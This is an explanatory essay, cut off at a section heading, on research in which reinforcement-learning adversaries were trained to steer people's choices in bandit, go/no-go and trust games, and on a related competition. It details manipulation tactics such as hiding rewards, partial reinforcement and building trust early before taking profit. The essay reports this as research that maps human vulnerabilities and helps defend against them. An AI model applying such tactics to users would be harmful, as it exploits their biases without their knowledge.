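# Using laboratory games to map human vulnerabilities to influence and to guard against AI manipulation

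## What the games are and what they are meant to show

Laboratory games are short, rule-bound tasks with small payoffs in which researchers record every choice a participant makes. Psychologists and economists use them to study how people learn from reward, hold back an impulse or decide whether to trust a stranger. In recent years, some researchers have had an algorithm run the game and trained it to steer the player towards a predetermined outcome. They call this algorithm an adversary. It exploits a vulnerability, which is a regularity in how people choose that someone else can use to move them towards an outcome they did not seek. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built adversaries for three games and tested them on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

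CSIRO, Australia's national science agency and Dezfouli's employer, publicised the study in February 2021. The fullest public statement was *AI can now learn to influence human behaviour* (Whittle, 2021), by the director of CSIRO's digital arm, Data61. Whittle wrote that an AI had learned to find weak points in people's habits and use them to influence decisions, and argued that the same method could also help the people being influenced. Software could recognise where someone is vulnerable and help them avoid a poor choice, or alert them when someone is influencing them online. It could even help them hide the weakness, for instance by clicking on pages that do not interest them.

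Whittle also called the findings "quite abstract" and the situations "limited and unrealistic". In a news release a few days earlier, CSIRO (2021) had similarly quoted Dezfouli as saying that the research was theoretical, though its implications were "potentially quite staggering". All three experiments tested steering people's behaviour, and no participants received a warning, so the idea that this work could help protect people from manipulation was still a proposal in 2021.

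Dezfouli and colleagues took their idea from image recognition, where researchers had found that a change to a picture too small for the eye to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Their purpose was also scientific. Steering a person reliably requires a model that predicts human choices well, even under unusual conditions, so trying to steer someone is a hard test of the model. A year earlier, *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had made a related proposal to compare models of choice by how far they let their users shape behaviour, instead of by the usual measure of how much past behaviour they explain.

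### Why researchers use games

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, explain the appeal of laboratory experiments with an example from labour economics, the question of whether workers repay a generous wage with harder work. In a real firm, effort is difficult to measure, and a high wage may only reflect the size of the firm or the productivity of the worker. In the laboratory, one participant plays the firm and offers a wage, and another plays the worker and picks an effort level that costs them money. The experimenter sees both choices and also decides who moves first, what each side knows and whether the pair will meet again. Real payment gives participants a reason to take their choices seriously. The experiment is fairly cheap, and other teams can repeat it.

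Games also provide a benchmark, which is important for judging whether someone has steered a player's choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives the example of two slot machines, one paying out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. The player has to learn which machine is better, but the experimenter already knows and can see every time the player picks the worse one. Outside the laboratory, it is usually much harder to tell what a person would have chosen without the influence, let alone what they should have chosen.

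The usual objection to these games is that they lack realism. Falk and Heckman reply that behaviour depends on many conditions, such as the stakes, the population and who is watching, and that no single setting, in the laboratory or outside it, reproduces the relevant conditions of every other. Applying a finding from one setting to another therefore requires a model of how the conditions affect behaviour. I think this is a good defence of using games to test theory, but it doesn't justify assuming that a weakness seen in a game will also appear on a shopping site.

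### The three games

The **bandit task** is named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The player chooses between two squares 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face (worth one cent in the 2020 study) or a sad face appears. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay, and the player gets the result assigned to the chosen square. The adversary tries to get the player to choose one particular square, the target option, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so it cannot make the target option pay every time.

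Suppose the left square is the target. On trial 1, the adversary puts a reward on the left square only, and the player picks left and sees a smiley face. On trial 2, neither square has a reward, and the player picks left again and sees a sad face. On trial 3, the adversary puts a reward on the right square, but the player stays on the left, sees another sad face, and never learns what the right square held. That reward still counts towards the right square's 25. Researchers score the game by its bias, the percentage of trials on which the player chooses the target. Since the two squares carry equal numbers of rewards, the baseline is 50%.

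In the **go/no-go task**, the player watches a stream of shapes and presses the space bar for one kind (say, an orange circle) but not for another (a blue triangle). The 2020 version had 350 trials, of which 315 (90%) were "go" trials and 35 were "no-go" trials. *Task-irrelevant odours affect both response inhibition and response readiness* explains that frequent go cues build up a strong tendency to respond, which the player has to suppress when the rare cue arrives. Pressing on a triangle is a failure of inhibition, while missing a circle usually indicates a lapse of attention.

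Perfect play means making no errors of either kind. The adversary controls only where the triangles fall in the sequence. It cannot add triangles or make them harder to see.

**The investor–trustee game.** Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, set out the standard rules. Two players meet for ten rounds. In each round the investor receives 20 units and sends some amount, *a*, to the trustee. The experimenter triples it, and the trustee then sends back any amount, *b*, between nothing and the full 3*a*. The round's earnings are:

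- investor: 20 − *a* + *b*
- trustee: 3*a* − *b*

Suppose the investor starts by sending 10 units. The trustee receives 30 and returns 15, so the investor ends the round with 25 and the trustee with 15. Encouraged, the investor sends all 20 of the second round's units. The trustee receives 60 and returns nothing. After two rounds the trustee has 75 units and the investor has 25, when keeping all the money would have left the investor with 40. In the 2020 study, the human was always the investor, the adversary played the trustee, and each unit was worth one cent to the human.

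In the game-theoretic solution for two players who care only about money, the investor never sends anything. The trustee has no reason to return money in round ten, so the investor should send nothing in that round. Round nine then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Hula and colleagues note that real people usually invest substantial amounts. Two players who follow the textbook solution share 20 units a round when they could share 60, so it would be odd to call investing a mistake. The benchmark is therefore less clear-cut here than in go/no-go, because trusting the other player is the sensible way to earn more but also lets a selfish trustee exploit the investor.

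### How a program learns to predict and steer a player

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the whole run. Nobody tells it which action was correct. This research uses reinforcement learning both as a theory of how the human player learns and as the method for training the adversary. In the bandit task, the player's reward is the smiley face, while the adversary gets a reward whenever the player picks the target option.

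Q-learning is a popular version of the theory of the player. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of what each option is worth, and after each choice moves the estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards what just happened:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (r − Q(old))

Here *r* is the reward (1 for a smiley face, 0 for a sad one), and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. Wilson and Collins call this rule by an older name, Rescorla–Wagner. The general form of Q-learning also counts the later rewards that an action makes possible, but that term drops out when each trial is independent of the others.

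For example, a player with α = 0.2 might value the left square at 0.5 and the right at 0.3. If the player picks left and sees a smiley face, the estimate for left rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The estimate for right stays at 0.3 because the player learned nothing about it.

A second rule, the softmax, turns estimates into choices by making the chance of choosing each option proportional to exp(β × Q). The choice is random when β is 0, and a player with a high β nearly always takes the option that looks better. If β is 5, the smiley face in the example raises the chance of choosing left on the next trial from 73% to 82%. A sad face straight afterwards would lower the estimate to 0.48 and the chance to 71%. Anyone who knows a player's α and β can therefore predict how a reward on each trial will change the chance of each choice, and can time rewards accordingly.

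But people may not follow this formula. For instance, some repeat their last choice whether or not it was rewarded, so Wilson and Collins add a second running tally with its own two parameters. The equations can capture a habit like this only if a researcher thinks of it and writes it in.

A recurrent neural network gets around this by learning the pattern from data. It carries a short list of numbers, its internal state, from one trial to the next. On each trial it takes in the player's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen, updates the state, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. The state summarises the game so far, and nobody specifies in advance what that summary should include. Training adjusts the network's weights until it gives high probability to the choices people actually made. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm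 of the probability the network gave it. A choice given 80% has a penalty of about 0.22, and one given 10% has a penalty of about 2.3.

Dezfouli and colleagues call the fitted network the learner model. Their networks were tiny, with between 3 and 10 units. Once the network is fitted, the adversary can train against it instead of a person, which matters because reinforcement learning needs far more games than volunteers could reasonably play. But the network is fitted only to ordinary play, so its predictions about people could be poor if the adversary pushes it into situations the data don't cover.

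### Persuasion, manipulation and their relatives

Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends on what the word means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) offers usable working definitions. It defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The paper treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

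Manipulation differs from coercion and nudging. Coercion restricts a person's options by force or threat, usually openly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) contrasts coercion's overt methods with the covert tactics of manipulation. Nudging changes how options are laid out but leaves all of them available, as when a form makes organ donation the default.

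These lines are hard to draw in practice. A surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% fatality rate, has told the truth and left the patient free to refuse, but the wording may well tip the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reports no agreement on which nudges of this kind are manipulative. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation. Some say that it bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss and most people would call them manipulative. Others treat it as pressure, or as trickery, which means trying to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator regards as faulty. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery view as the most influential account but argues that it also fails.

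Manipulation by AI systems is also hard to measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that definitions draw on four things: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Each is hard to establish. Even asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes.

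Games make some of this easier, because the researchers write the adversary's incentive into its reward and any harm amounts to a few cents. But the three games don't fit the definitions equally well. The bandit task is probably the clearest case of manipulation. The player sees nothing false and can pick either square at any time, but isn't told about the influence, which works through the way people learn from reward. Rearranging triangles in the go/no-go task seems closer to making the task harder than to manipulating the player, because the player's goals and beliefs don't change. In the investor–trustee game, the investor can reason about the repayments as evidence about the trustee. If a selfish trustee repays generously to look trustworthy, the investor is reasoning normally from misleading evidence, which is closer to deception.

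## An AI trained to steer players in three games

Dezfouli and colleagues used much the same procedure for all three games. They fitted a learner model to records of one group's ordinary play, trained an adversary against the model, and then ran the adversary on a new group. The adversary moved people in the intended direction in all three games. The shift was large in the bandit task, but in the go/no-go task it amounted to about two extra mistakes in 350 trials.

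### Building the adversary

The learner model comes first. Training adjusts its weights, written Θ, to make this total as small as possible:

L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Here *n* runs over the players and *t* over the trials each completed, *a* is the action player *n* took on trial *t*, and π is the probability the network had given to that action. The formula adds up the prediction penalties described earlier over every choice in the data. A network that had learned nothing and gave each square in the bandit task a 50% chance would have a penalty of 0.69 per trial, or about 69 for a game of 100 trials. A lower total means the network has learned some regularity in how people choose.

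A flexible network can also memorise quirks of its training data. To guard against this, the researchers split each data set into ten parts, trained the network on nine, checked its predictions on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. They used the results to decide how large to make the network and when to stop training. Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement that the best sizes were 10 units for the human bandit data, 8 for go/no-go and 3 for the investor–trustee game.

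An earlier experiment supports using a network instead of an equation. In *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), 101 people pressed a left or a right button to earn chocolates and crackers. In each 40-second block, one button gave rewards more often than the other. About a third of the participants had depression, a third had bipolar disorder, and a third had neither. Those with depression and those with neither diagnosis were more likely to switch buttons after a reward than after no reward. Ordinary Q-learning can't produce this pattern with any values of α and β, because a reward raises the estimate for the chosen button and so makes a repeat more likely. A network trained only to predict the next press learned the pattern. It also predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than four hand-written models did.

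This matters for steering because an adversary built on the wrong equation would misjudge the effect of its own rewards.

Once the learner model fits, the researchers freeze its weights and train the adversary against it. The model still reacts to rewards within a game because its internal state changes from trial to trial, but how it reacts remains what it learned from the human data.

Training on people instead would have been impractically slow and expensive. For the bandit task alone, the researchers tried 18 combinations of training settings, evaluated each one at nine points during training, and simulated 2,000 games at each evaluation. Picking the best version therefore took 324,000 games of 100 trials each, not counting the training itself. Running those games with people, at the 40 cents each participant received for taking part, would have cost about $130,000.

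The researchers could have trained the adversary directly on the recorded games, but they kept the learner model because it makes the adversary easier to interpret. They later worked out the adversary's tactics by watching how each of its moves changed the model's predicted choices.

In the bandit task and the investor–trustee game, the adversary is closed-loop, meaning it reacts to the player's choices. Before each bandit trial, it receives the learner model's internal state, the model's predicted chance that each square will be chosen, the trial number, and the number of rewards already placed on each square. It estimates the long-run value of each of its four possible reward placements. Because training maximises the number of target choices over the whole game, the adversary can learn to save a reward for when it would be more useful.

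The task software ensures that each square gets exactly 25 rewards. It blocks the adversary from placing more, and if the adversary has placed too few, it adds the missing rewards in the final trials. For example, if the right square has only 15 rewards after 90 trials, the software places one there on each of the last ten. In the go/no-go task, the equivalent limit is the fixed number of triangles. The investor–trustee game has no such quota, but the adversary can repay only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the investor's tripled contribution.

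When a closed-loop adversary plays a real person, the learner model takes in the person's choices and rewards instead of making choices itself. It updates its internal state and passes that state to the adversary, which sets the next reward. The adversary uses the same learner model for every player, so it needs no information about a player before the first trial and adapts to each one only from what happens during the game.

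### The bandit task

Before involving people, the researchers tested their method on simulated players, called Q-learners, whose formula they knew. They fitted a learner model to games played by 1,000 Q-learners, then trained an adversary against that model. The adversary achieved a bias of 73.8% against the learner model and 73.4% against actual Q-learners, so the model was a good substitute for the Q-learners even though it had not been given their formula. Dan and Loewenstein had reached 70% in simulation with a dynamic schedule, but they had designed it for the Q-learning model from the start.

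Against Q-learners, the adversary placed only a few rewards on the target in the first half of the game and none on the other square, which kept the chance of choosing the target at around 70 to 80%. The example player from earlier, with α = 0.2 and β = 5, shows why a few rewards are enough. If the other square has never given a reward, its estimate sinks towards 0, and a target estimate of only 0.2 then gives a 73% chance of choosing the target. Rewarding roughly every fifth choice of the target will hold its estimate near that level. Towards the end of the game, the adversary used up the other square's 25 rewards when the player was likely to choose the target, and rewarded the target more often to offset any that the player did find.

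For the human version, the researchers trained the learner model on data from games played by 484 people, which Dan and Loewenstein had published in preparation for a competition on the same task. They then tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target on 70% of trials on average, well above the 50% baseline (P < 0.001). In simulation, the learner model chose the target on 76.4% of trials. People were therefore harder to steer than the model, and the adversary's advantage over chance was about three quarters as large with them as in simulation.

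The adversary's main tactic relies on players seeing only the result for the square they choose. It places both squares' rewards on trials where the player will probably choose the target, so the player is likely to find the target's rewards and miss the other square's. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the non-target rewards. If the adversary placed each reward when the player had an 85% chance of choosing the target, the player would find about 21 of the target's 25 rewards and only about 4 of the other square's 25. Anyone who judged the squares by those results would conclude that the target was much better, although both carry the same number of rewards.

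The adversary first has to get the player to favour the target. In one simulated game, it began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player had settled there, it switched to partial reinforcement, rewarding only some of the choices. This barely changed the player's preference and saved rewards for later. When the player strayed to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

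In a second simulated game, the adversary used a subtler version of the same idea against a player who tended to alternate. When this player tried the non-target square and found nothing, they usually went back to the target on the next trial. The adversary put a reward on the non-target square on that trial, so the player kept checking the square and missing its rewards. The 2019 experiment gives some reason to think that real people also alternate like this. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues found regular back-and-forth switching between the two buttons, particularly among people with bipolar disorder. Their hand-written models could not reproduce the longer patterns.

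**The swap test.** Dezfouli and colleagues also checked whether the two adversaries had simply found the same trick. They ran the adversary trained for people against the learner model of Q-learners, and the adversary trained for Q-learners against the learner model of people. The average bias in each pairing was:

| Adversary trained for | Against the model of Q-learners | Against the model of people |
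|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

The study's most informative result is probably that each adversary lost most of its effect against the kind of player it wasn't trained for. This suggests that the adversary trained for people exploits something specific to how people choose, beyond the fact that they learn from reward. It also means that weaknesses derived from the textbook formula would have been a poor guide to human ones. Dan and Loewenstein had seen a similar drop in simulations, where a dynamic schedule built for a different model of choice moved Q-learners only to 52%. All four figures in the table come from simulations, though, and no participants played against the adversary trained for Q-learners, so the 58.1% is a prediction about people.

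The study compares the 70% bias with an even split, not with what a simpler method could have achieved on the same people. In the competition that followed, a hand-written rule described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reached 69.8%. The result is therefore good evidence that someone who controls the timing of rewards can steer people, but weak evidence that doing so takes a neural network. The network's advantage is that nobody had to devise the tactics beforehand.

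The bandit adversary also cannot steer a player who tosses a coin on every trial, because it works by anticipating the player's choices. Such a player would choose the target half the time under any schedule and could expect to find 25 of the 50 rewards.

### The go/no-go task

In this task the adversary controls only the order of the shapes. It is open-loop, meaning that it does not see how the player responds. It uses only the trial number and how many shapes of each kind have already appeared to set the probability that the next shape will be a triangle. The sequences therefore differ between players only by chance.

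The researchers first trained the learner model on 770 people's games, in which the triangles appeared at random. They then tested the adversary on 139 people, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (P < 0.001). This 23% increase amounts to only 2.2 extra errors per person and raises the error rate from 2.7% of trials to 3.3%. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may seem modest, but argue that the task is "extremely austere", so any significant change is an achievement. This is fair, since the adversary could only reorder 35 triangles among 315 circles and had no information about whether the player was paying attention.

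The averages exclude people who made 32 or more errors. The researchers set this cut-off at the 75th percentile of performance in the random-order games and applied it to the people who faced the adversary too. A cut-off like this makes sense because someone who pressed the space bar on every trial, without looking at the shapes, would make exactly 35 errors, one for each triangle, whatever the order. But it selects people by their number of errors, which is also what the experiment measures. If the adversary pushed some people from 30 errors to 33, they would be excluded and the reported effect would be too small. The bandit task and the investor–trustee game had no exclusions.

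The order of data collection is another reason for some caution. The researchers ran the random-order games first and the adversary's games afterwards, rather than randomly assigning people from a single pool to the two conditions. Some of the difference could reflect who was working on Mechanical Turk at the time. This matters more here than in the bandit task because the effect is only two errors.

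The adversary spread the triangles over the whole game but put more of them towards the end. In the random-order games, people had made more mistakes on triangles as the task went on, so a late triangle was more likely to cause an error. Saving all 35 for the last few minutes would probably have backfired, because triangles would no longer have been rare and players would have needed to stay alert only for a short time.

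Most people would guess that attention fades during a dull task. The experiment shows that an open-loop schedule, which does not respond to the player's behaviour, can exploit this lapse. Anyone who controls the order of events could therefore use such a schedule on people they cannot observe, whereas the bandit adversary needs a record of each choice as the player makes it.

### The investor–trustee game

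To train the learner model for the third game, the researchers had 232 people play the investor against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They generally invested more after a round in which the trustee returned a larger share. A selfish trustee can therefore attract larger investments by repaying generously, but doing so reduces its profit from each one.

The researchers trained two adversaries with different objectives. The MAX adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and its reward in each round was its own earnings. The FAIR adversary tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. It received no reward for the first nine rounds, then a penalty at the end equal to the gap between the two totals.

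In a fair round, both players end with the same amount. If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee then returns 10, the investor has 20 − 10 + 10 = 20 and the trustee has 30 − 10 = 20. More generally, if the investor sends *a* and the trustee returns *b*, they end up equal when *b* = 2*a* − 10, and each then has 10 + *a*.

| Investor sends | Trustee receives | Repayment that equalises the round | Each player ends with |
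|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | none | investor at least 16, trustee at most 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 (33%) | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 20 (44%) | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 |

For investments below 5, the formula gives a negative repayment. Even a trustee who returns nothing will finish the round behind, because the investor has kept more than 15 units and the tripled investment comes to less than 15. The FAIR adversary cannot close this gap within the round, so it has to get the investor to send more or make up the difference in later rounds.

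The adversary can return only multiples of 25%, so it cannot return exactly a third of 30 units. Returning 25% leaves the trustee 5 units ahead, and returning 50% leaves the investor 10 units ahead. Two rounds at 25% and one at 50% would balance exactly. The adversary did something similar. For investments of around 10 units, it returned about 30% on average, and it balanced the totals over the whole game rather than in each round.

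The researchers tested the MAX adversary on 209 people and the FAIR adversary on 155. The MAX adversary earned significantly more than either the FAIR adversary or the random trustee, and the FAIR adversary left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two did (P < 0.001 for both results). Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than they had in simulation. The researchers suggest this might be partly due to differences between the people in the training and test groups.

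The MAX adversary began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Its early repayments were highest for cautious investors. If someone sent about a fifth of their money, it might return 75% of the tripled amount. An investor who sent 4 units would get back 9 and finish the round with 25, which is 5 more than if they had sent nothing. The trustee would keep only 3 units, but it could gain far more if the investor then sent 12 or 16.

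Comparison with a random trustee is an easy test of steering, however. A random trustee returns half of what it receives on average, so any trustee that keeps more than half will earn more, as long as its partner does not cut investments too far. The MAX adversary's higher earnings therefore show that it struck a good balance between keeping money and encouraging investment, but not that it got people to invest more than they otherwise would have. The evidence for a change in behaviour is clearer for the FAIR adversary, whose investors sent more as the rounds went on.

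Dezfouli and colleagues present the FAIR adversary as proof that the same method can serve cooperative ends. That seems right, but equal earnings are a narrow goal. If the investor sends 10 units and the earnings are split equally, the investor ends with 20, the same as if they had kept the money, and the trustee takes the whole gain. If the investor sends 5, an equal split leaves them 5 units worse off than if they had sent nothing. The investor profits from an equal split only by sending more than 10. The adversary's objective depends only on the gap between the players' earnings, so a game in which both earn 200 units gets the same perfect score as one in which both earn 300.

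At Google DeepMind, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues later applied the same procedure in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). They studied a game in which four players receive money from a shared pool and decide how much to give back. Contributions grow by 40%, but the pool runs out if too many players keep what they get. The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, and then trained an AI to divide up the pool so as to maximise the players' total earnings. With 40 new groups of people, the AI produced earnings about 150% greater than the best of three hand-written rules, partly by giving less for a while to players who had not contributed and then letting them back in. Steering of this kind can leave people better off, though like the adversaries it relies on a model of how people will react and control over what they receive.

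The MAX and FAIR adversaries both made high repayments in the early rounds, when investments were low, to build trust. Later, the FAIR adversary began to repay in proportion to the investment, while the MAX adversary began to take its profit. An investor looking for signs of manipulation in the first few rounds might see the same generosity from both, which makes manipulation difficult to guard against.

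### What the researchers leave open

The limit that Dezfouli and colleagues discuss most is that the learner model may predict badly in situations its training data don't cover. Researchers who study reinforcement learning from fixed data sets call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) explains that estimates can be arbitrarily bad without enough data nearby. Since the adversary searches for whatever has the biggest effect on the learner model, it could exploit a flaw in the model that people don't share.

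The researchers used small networks to reduce this risk, and the results with people suggest that it did not ruin any of the three experiments. The risk may still explain part of the drop from 76.4% to 70% in the bandit task. Dan and Loewenstein describe the rewards in their published games as following schedules fixed in advance, so a learner model trained on those games would have had no examples of rewards that respond to the player's last move. The only explanation Dezfouli and colleagues mention for the drop is a possible difference between the groups of people. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

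As a remedy, they also propose testing the adversary on people, adding those games to the training data, refitting the learner model and repeating the process. They conjecture that this will often converge on the desired behaviour, but did not try it. Koster and colleagues did use a version of this loop, retraining their AI on data from their earlier experiments before a final round of tests.

The other open question is how the adversaries' tactics relate to known cognitive biases. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the tactics can be seen as "distilled, implicit generalizations" of those biases, and leave the connection to future research. This gap is important if the aim is to map human weaknesses. The learner model and the adversary both store what they have learned as numerical weights, so neither provides a list of weaknesses that a teacher or regulator could read. The researchers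 based their descriptions of burning, partial reinforcement and winning back players on their reading of sample simulations, and did not test each tactic separately on people to measure its effect. Koster and colleagues went further in interpreting their own AI. They studied its policy, wrote a simple rule to imitate it, and found that the rule worked about as well and was more popular with players.

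In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later tried to make the weaknesses readable by using even smaller networks. They fitted four-unit networks to human play in bandit and go/no-go tasks, with and without an adversary, and then looked for fixed points, the levels at which a network's preference settles if the same event keeps happening. In the bandit task, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice of one option moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary, on a scale where zero means indifference. George and colleagues report no significant change in the fixed points for rewarded choices. This would fit partial reinforcement, in which the adversary teaches players to stay with the target even when it goes unrewarded.

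In the same analysis, people differed in how easily an adversary could steer them, and the fixed points in their ordinary play predicted some of the difference (a correlation of −0.60). About 36% of players resisted the adversary, and they had started out nearly indifferent between the options. George and colleagues propose using such measurements to audit systems that control rewards, by checking users' records for unusual drift. An attacker could also use the same measurements to choose which users to target.

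## A competition to bias a choice between two equal options

Dezfouli and colleagues took their bandit task from a contest. In June 2019, Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition and invited research teams to submit reward schedules, which set the trials, out of 100, on which each option gives a reward. The same quota of 25 rewards per option applied, and the schedule that got people to choose the target most often would win. In the rules on the competition website, they also asked each team for a short explanation of the principle behind its entry. The winning schedules therefore come with a stated idea about what makes people steerable, unlike a trained adversary's weights.

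The organisers wanted to compare two ways of influencing people. Choice architecture relies on psychological rules of thumb, such as the primacy effect, in which first impressions tend to carry extra weight. Choice engineering, a term used by Dan and Loewenstein, relies on a quantitative model that predicts both the direction and the size of a reward's effect on the next choice. Each team declared itself an architect or an engineer.

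If rewards were unlimited, both camps would advise rewarding every choice of the target and never the other option. Because the two options have equal quotas of rewards, the only problem is when to give them. Dan and Loewenstein compare this to running a weekly seminar with a few very good guest speakers, whose talks the organiser must schedule so that students keep coming all year.

### Two tracks

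In the static track, a team fixed the whole schedule in advance and every player got the same one. The team had to pick 25 of the 100 trials for the target's rewards and, separately, 25 for the other option's, so the number of possible schedules is:

C(100, 25) × C(100, 25) ≈ (2.4 × 10²³)² ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁶

A computer that checked a billion schedules a second would need about 2 × 10³⁰ years to check them all. An engineer can still search for a better schedule, for example by running one on simulated players, changing it slightly, keeping the change if the bias increases, and repeating. An architect has no simulated players and must reason from general principles to a single schedule.

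Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the difference with simulated Q-learners. Their naive architect used the primacy effect, putting all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end. This produced a bias of only 55%. The early rewards attract the player, but the preference fades during the long middle stretch without rewards, and the other option gives a reward in every one of the last 25 trials. A schedule optimised for Q-learners produced a bias of 64%. A third schedule, optimised for a different model of choice called CATIE, produced only 53%, so a team with the wrong model could do worse than a team with no model.

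In the dynamic track, teams submitted a computer program instead of a fixed list. Before each trial, the program received the player's choices so far and the rewards already placed, and determined which options would carry a reward. A program can follow a fixed list regardless of the player's choices, so the best possible dynamic entry is at least as good as the best static one.

The organisers released records of people playing the game to help teams tune their models. According to *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*, 400 people had played under 20 random schedules, with 20 people on each. Another 100 had played a version with 33 rewards on one option and 17 on the other. This version broke the competition's rules but was useful for measuring how fast people learn.

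The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom played under one schedule. They used a procedure called successive rejects, which tries every schedule on some players, then drops the worst ones and gives the remaining sessions to the other schedules. This gives precise estimates for the leading entries and rougher ones for those dropped early.

### The static winner and how it models people

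Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein reported the static results in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). The winning schedule came from CATIE, a model that had done very badly against simulated Q-learners. CATIE stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev introduced it in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017).

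Q-learning keeps one running estimate for each option, while a **contingent-average** rule uses earlier trials that resemble the present one. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic version. The player remembers the last *k* outcomes, finds the earlier trials that followed the same *k* outcomes, and chooses the option with the highest average reward on those trials.

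Suppose the target pays on every third click. After eight clicks on it, a player has seen two misses, a reward, two misses, a reward, and two more misses. With *k* = 2, the relevant clicks are the third and sixth, because both came after two misses. Both paid, so the player expects a reward and picks the target again. The Q-learner from earlier (α = 0.2, β = 5) is less likely to choose the target when a reward is due. Once its estimates settle into a repeating cycle, its estimate for the target is about 0.41 just after a reward and about 0.26 after two misses. If its estimate for the other option is 0, it chooses the target 89% of the time just after a reward and 79% of the time when the next reward is due.

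Rules of this kind can require a lot of memory. An earlier model by Plonsky and colleagues needed *k* = 14 to fit their data. That gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible histories, and players had only 100 trials to learn about them. Feher da Silva and colleagues point out that people can hold only about four items in working memory. CATIE explains the same behaviour with less memory because its other components account for part of it.

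**Trend.** Judging by its name, this component reacts to whether recent payoffs have been getting better or worse, which a long-run average would hide.

**Inertia** is the tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of the outcome. Later evidence suggests that this tendency is strong. According to SciTechDaily's *Psychologists Find Past Actions Influence Decisions More Than Previously Thought*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel analysed 15 datasets of decisions by more than 700 people and found that a model combining reward learning with simple repetition explained the data best. People also rated options more highly when they had chosen them more often.

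**Exploration** means trying something other than the option that currently looks best. Plonsky and Erev connect changes of choice with surprise. An earlier paper, *On Surprise, Change, and the Effect of Recent Outcomes* (Nevo and Erev, 2012), found that an unexpectedly good payoff can make people less likely to repeat the choice that produced it, whereas ordinary Q-learning predicts that they become more likely to repeat it.

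Another pattern in the 2017 paper shows why these additions matter. After a rare win from a risky option, people were fairly likely to choose it again on the next trial and least likely on the trial after that. The likelihood then rose for about 15 trials before falling again. In Q-learning, a win raises the option's estimated value and the win's influence then fades, so nothing produces a second rise. Designers in this competition control only timing, and one who relied on Q-learning would misjudge when players were about to leave.

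The CATIE schedule's bias was probably about 65%. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' two dynamic entries reached 70.4% and 69.2%. They compare these with an entry that appears to be the static winner, and the confidence intervals for the differences centre on about five percentage points. Their statistics also imply that around 600 people played under that schedule, far more than under either dynamic entry.

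Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. In the 2019 simulations, by contrast, the schedule built for Q-learners had easily beaten the one built for CATIE. The newer result for Q-learning agrees with the swap test that Dezfouli and colleagues ran in simulation.

The lead over intuition is less secure. In *Behind RaCaS*, Haran Shani-Narkiss reports that his team's best static schedule reached roughly 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner's result. He and Oren Amsalem had designed it without a quantitative model. They clustered the target's rewards early and left many of the other option's rewards until the end. They also hid some of those rewards, assuming that people rarely switch straight after a win. Technion UK's statement could still be true of intuitive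 schedules as a group, but a tie between the best model and the best intuition supports choice engineering much less than a clear win would. I think the static track is better evidence about which model to use than about whether a designer needs one.

### RaCaS and the pull of a pattern

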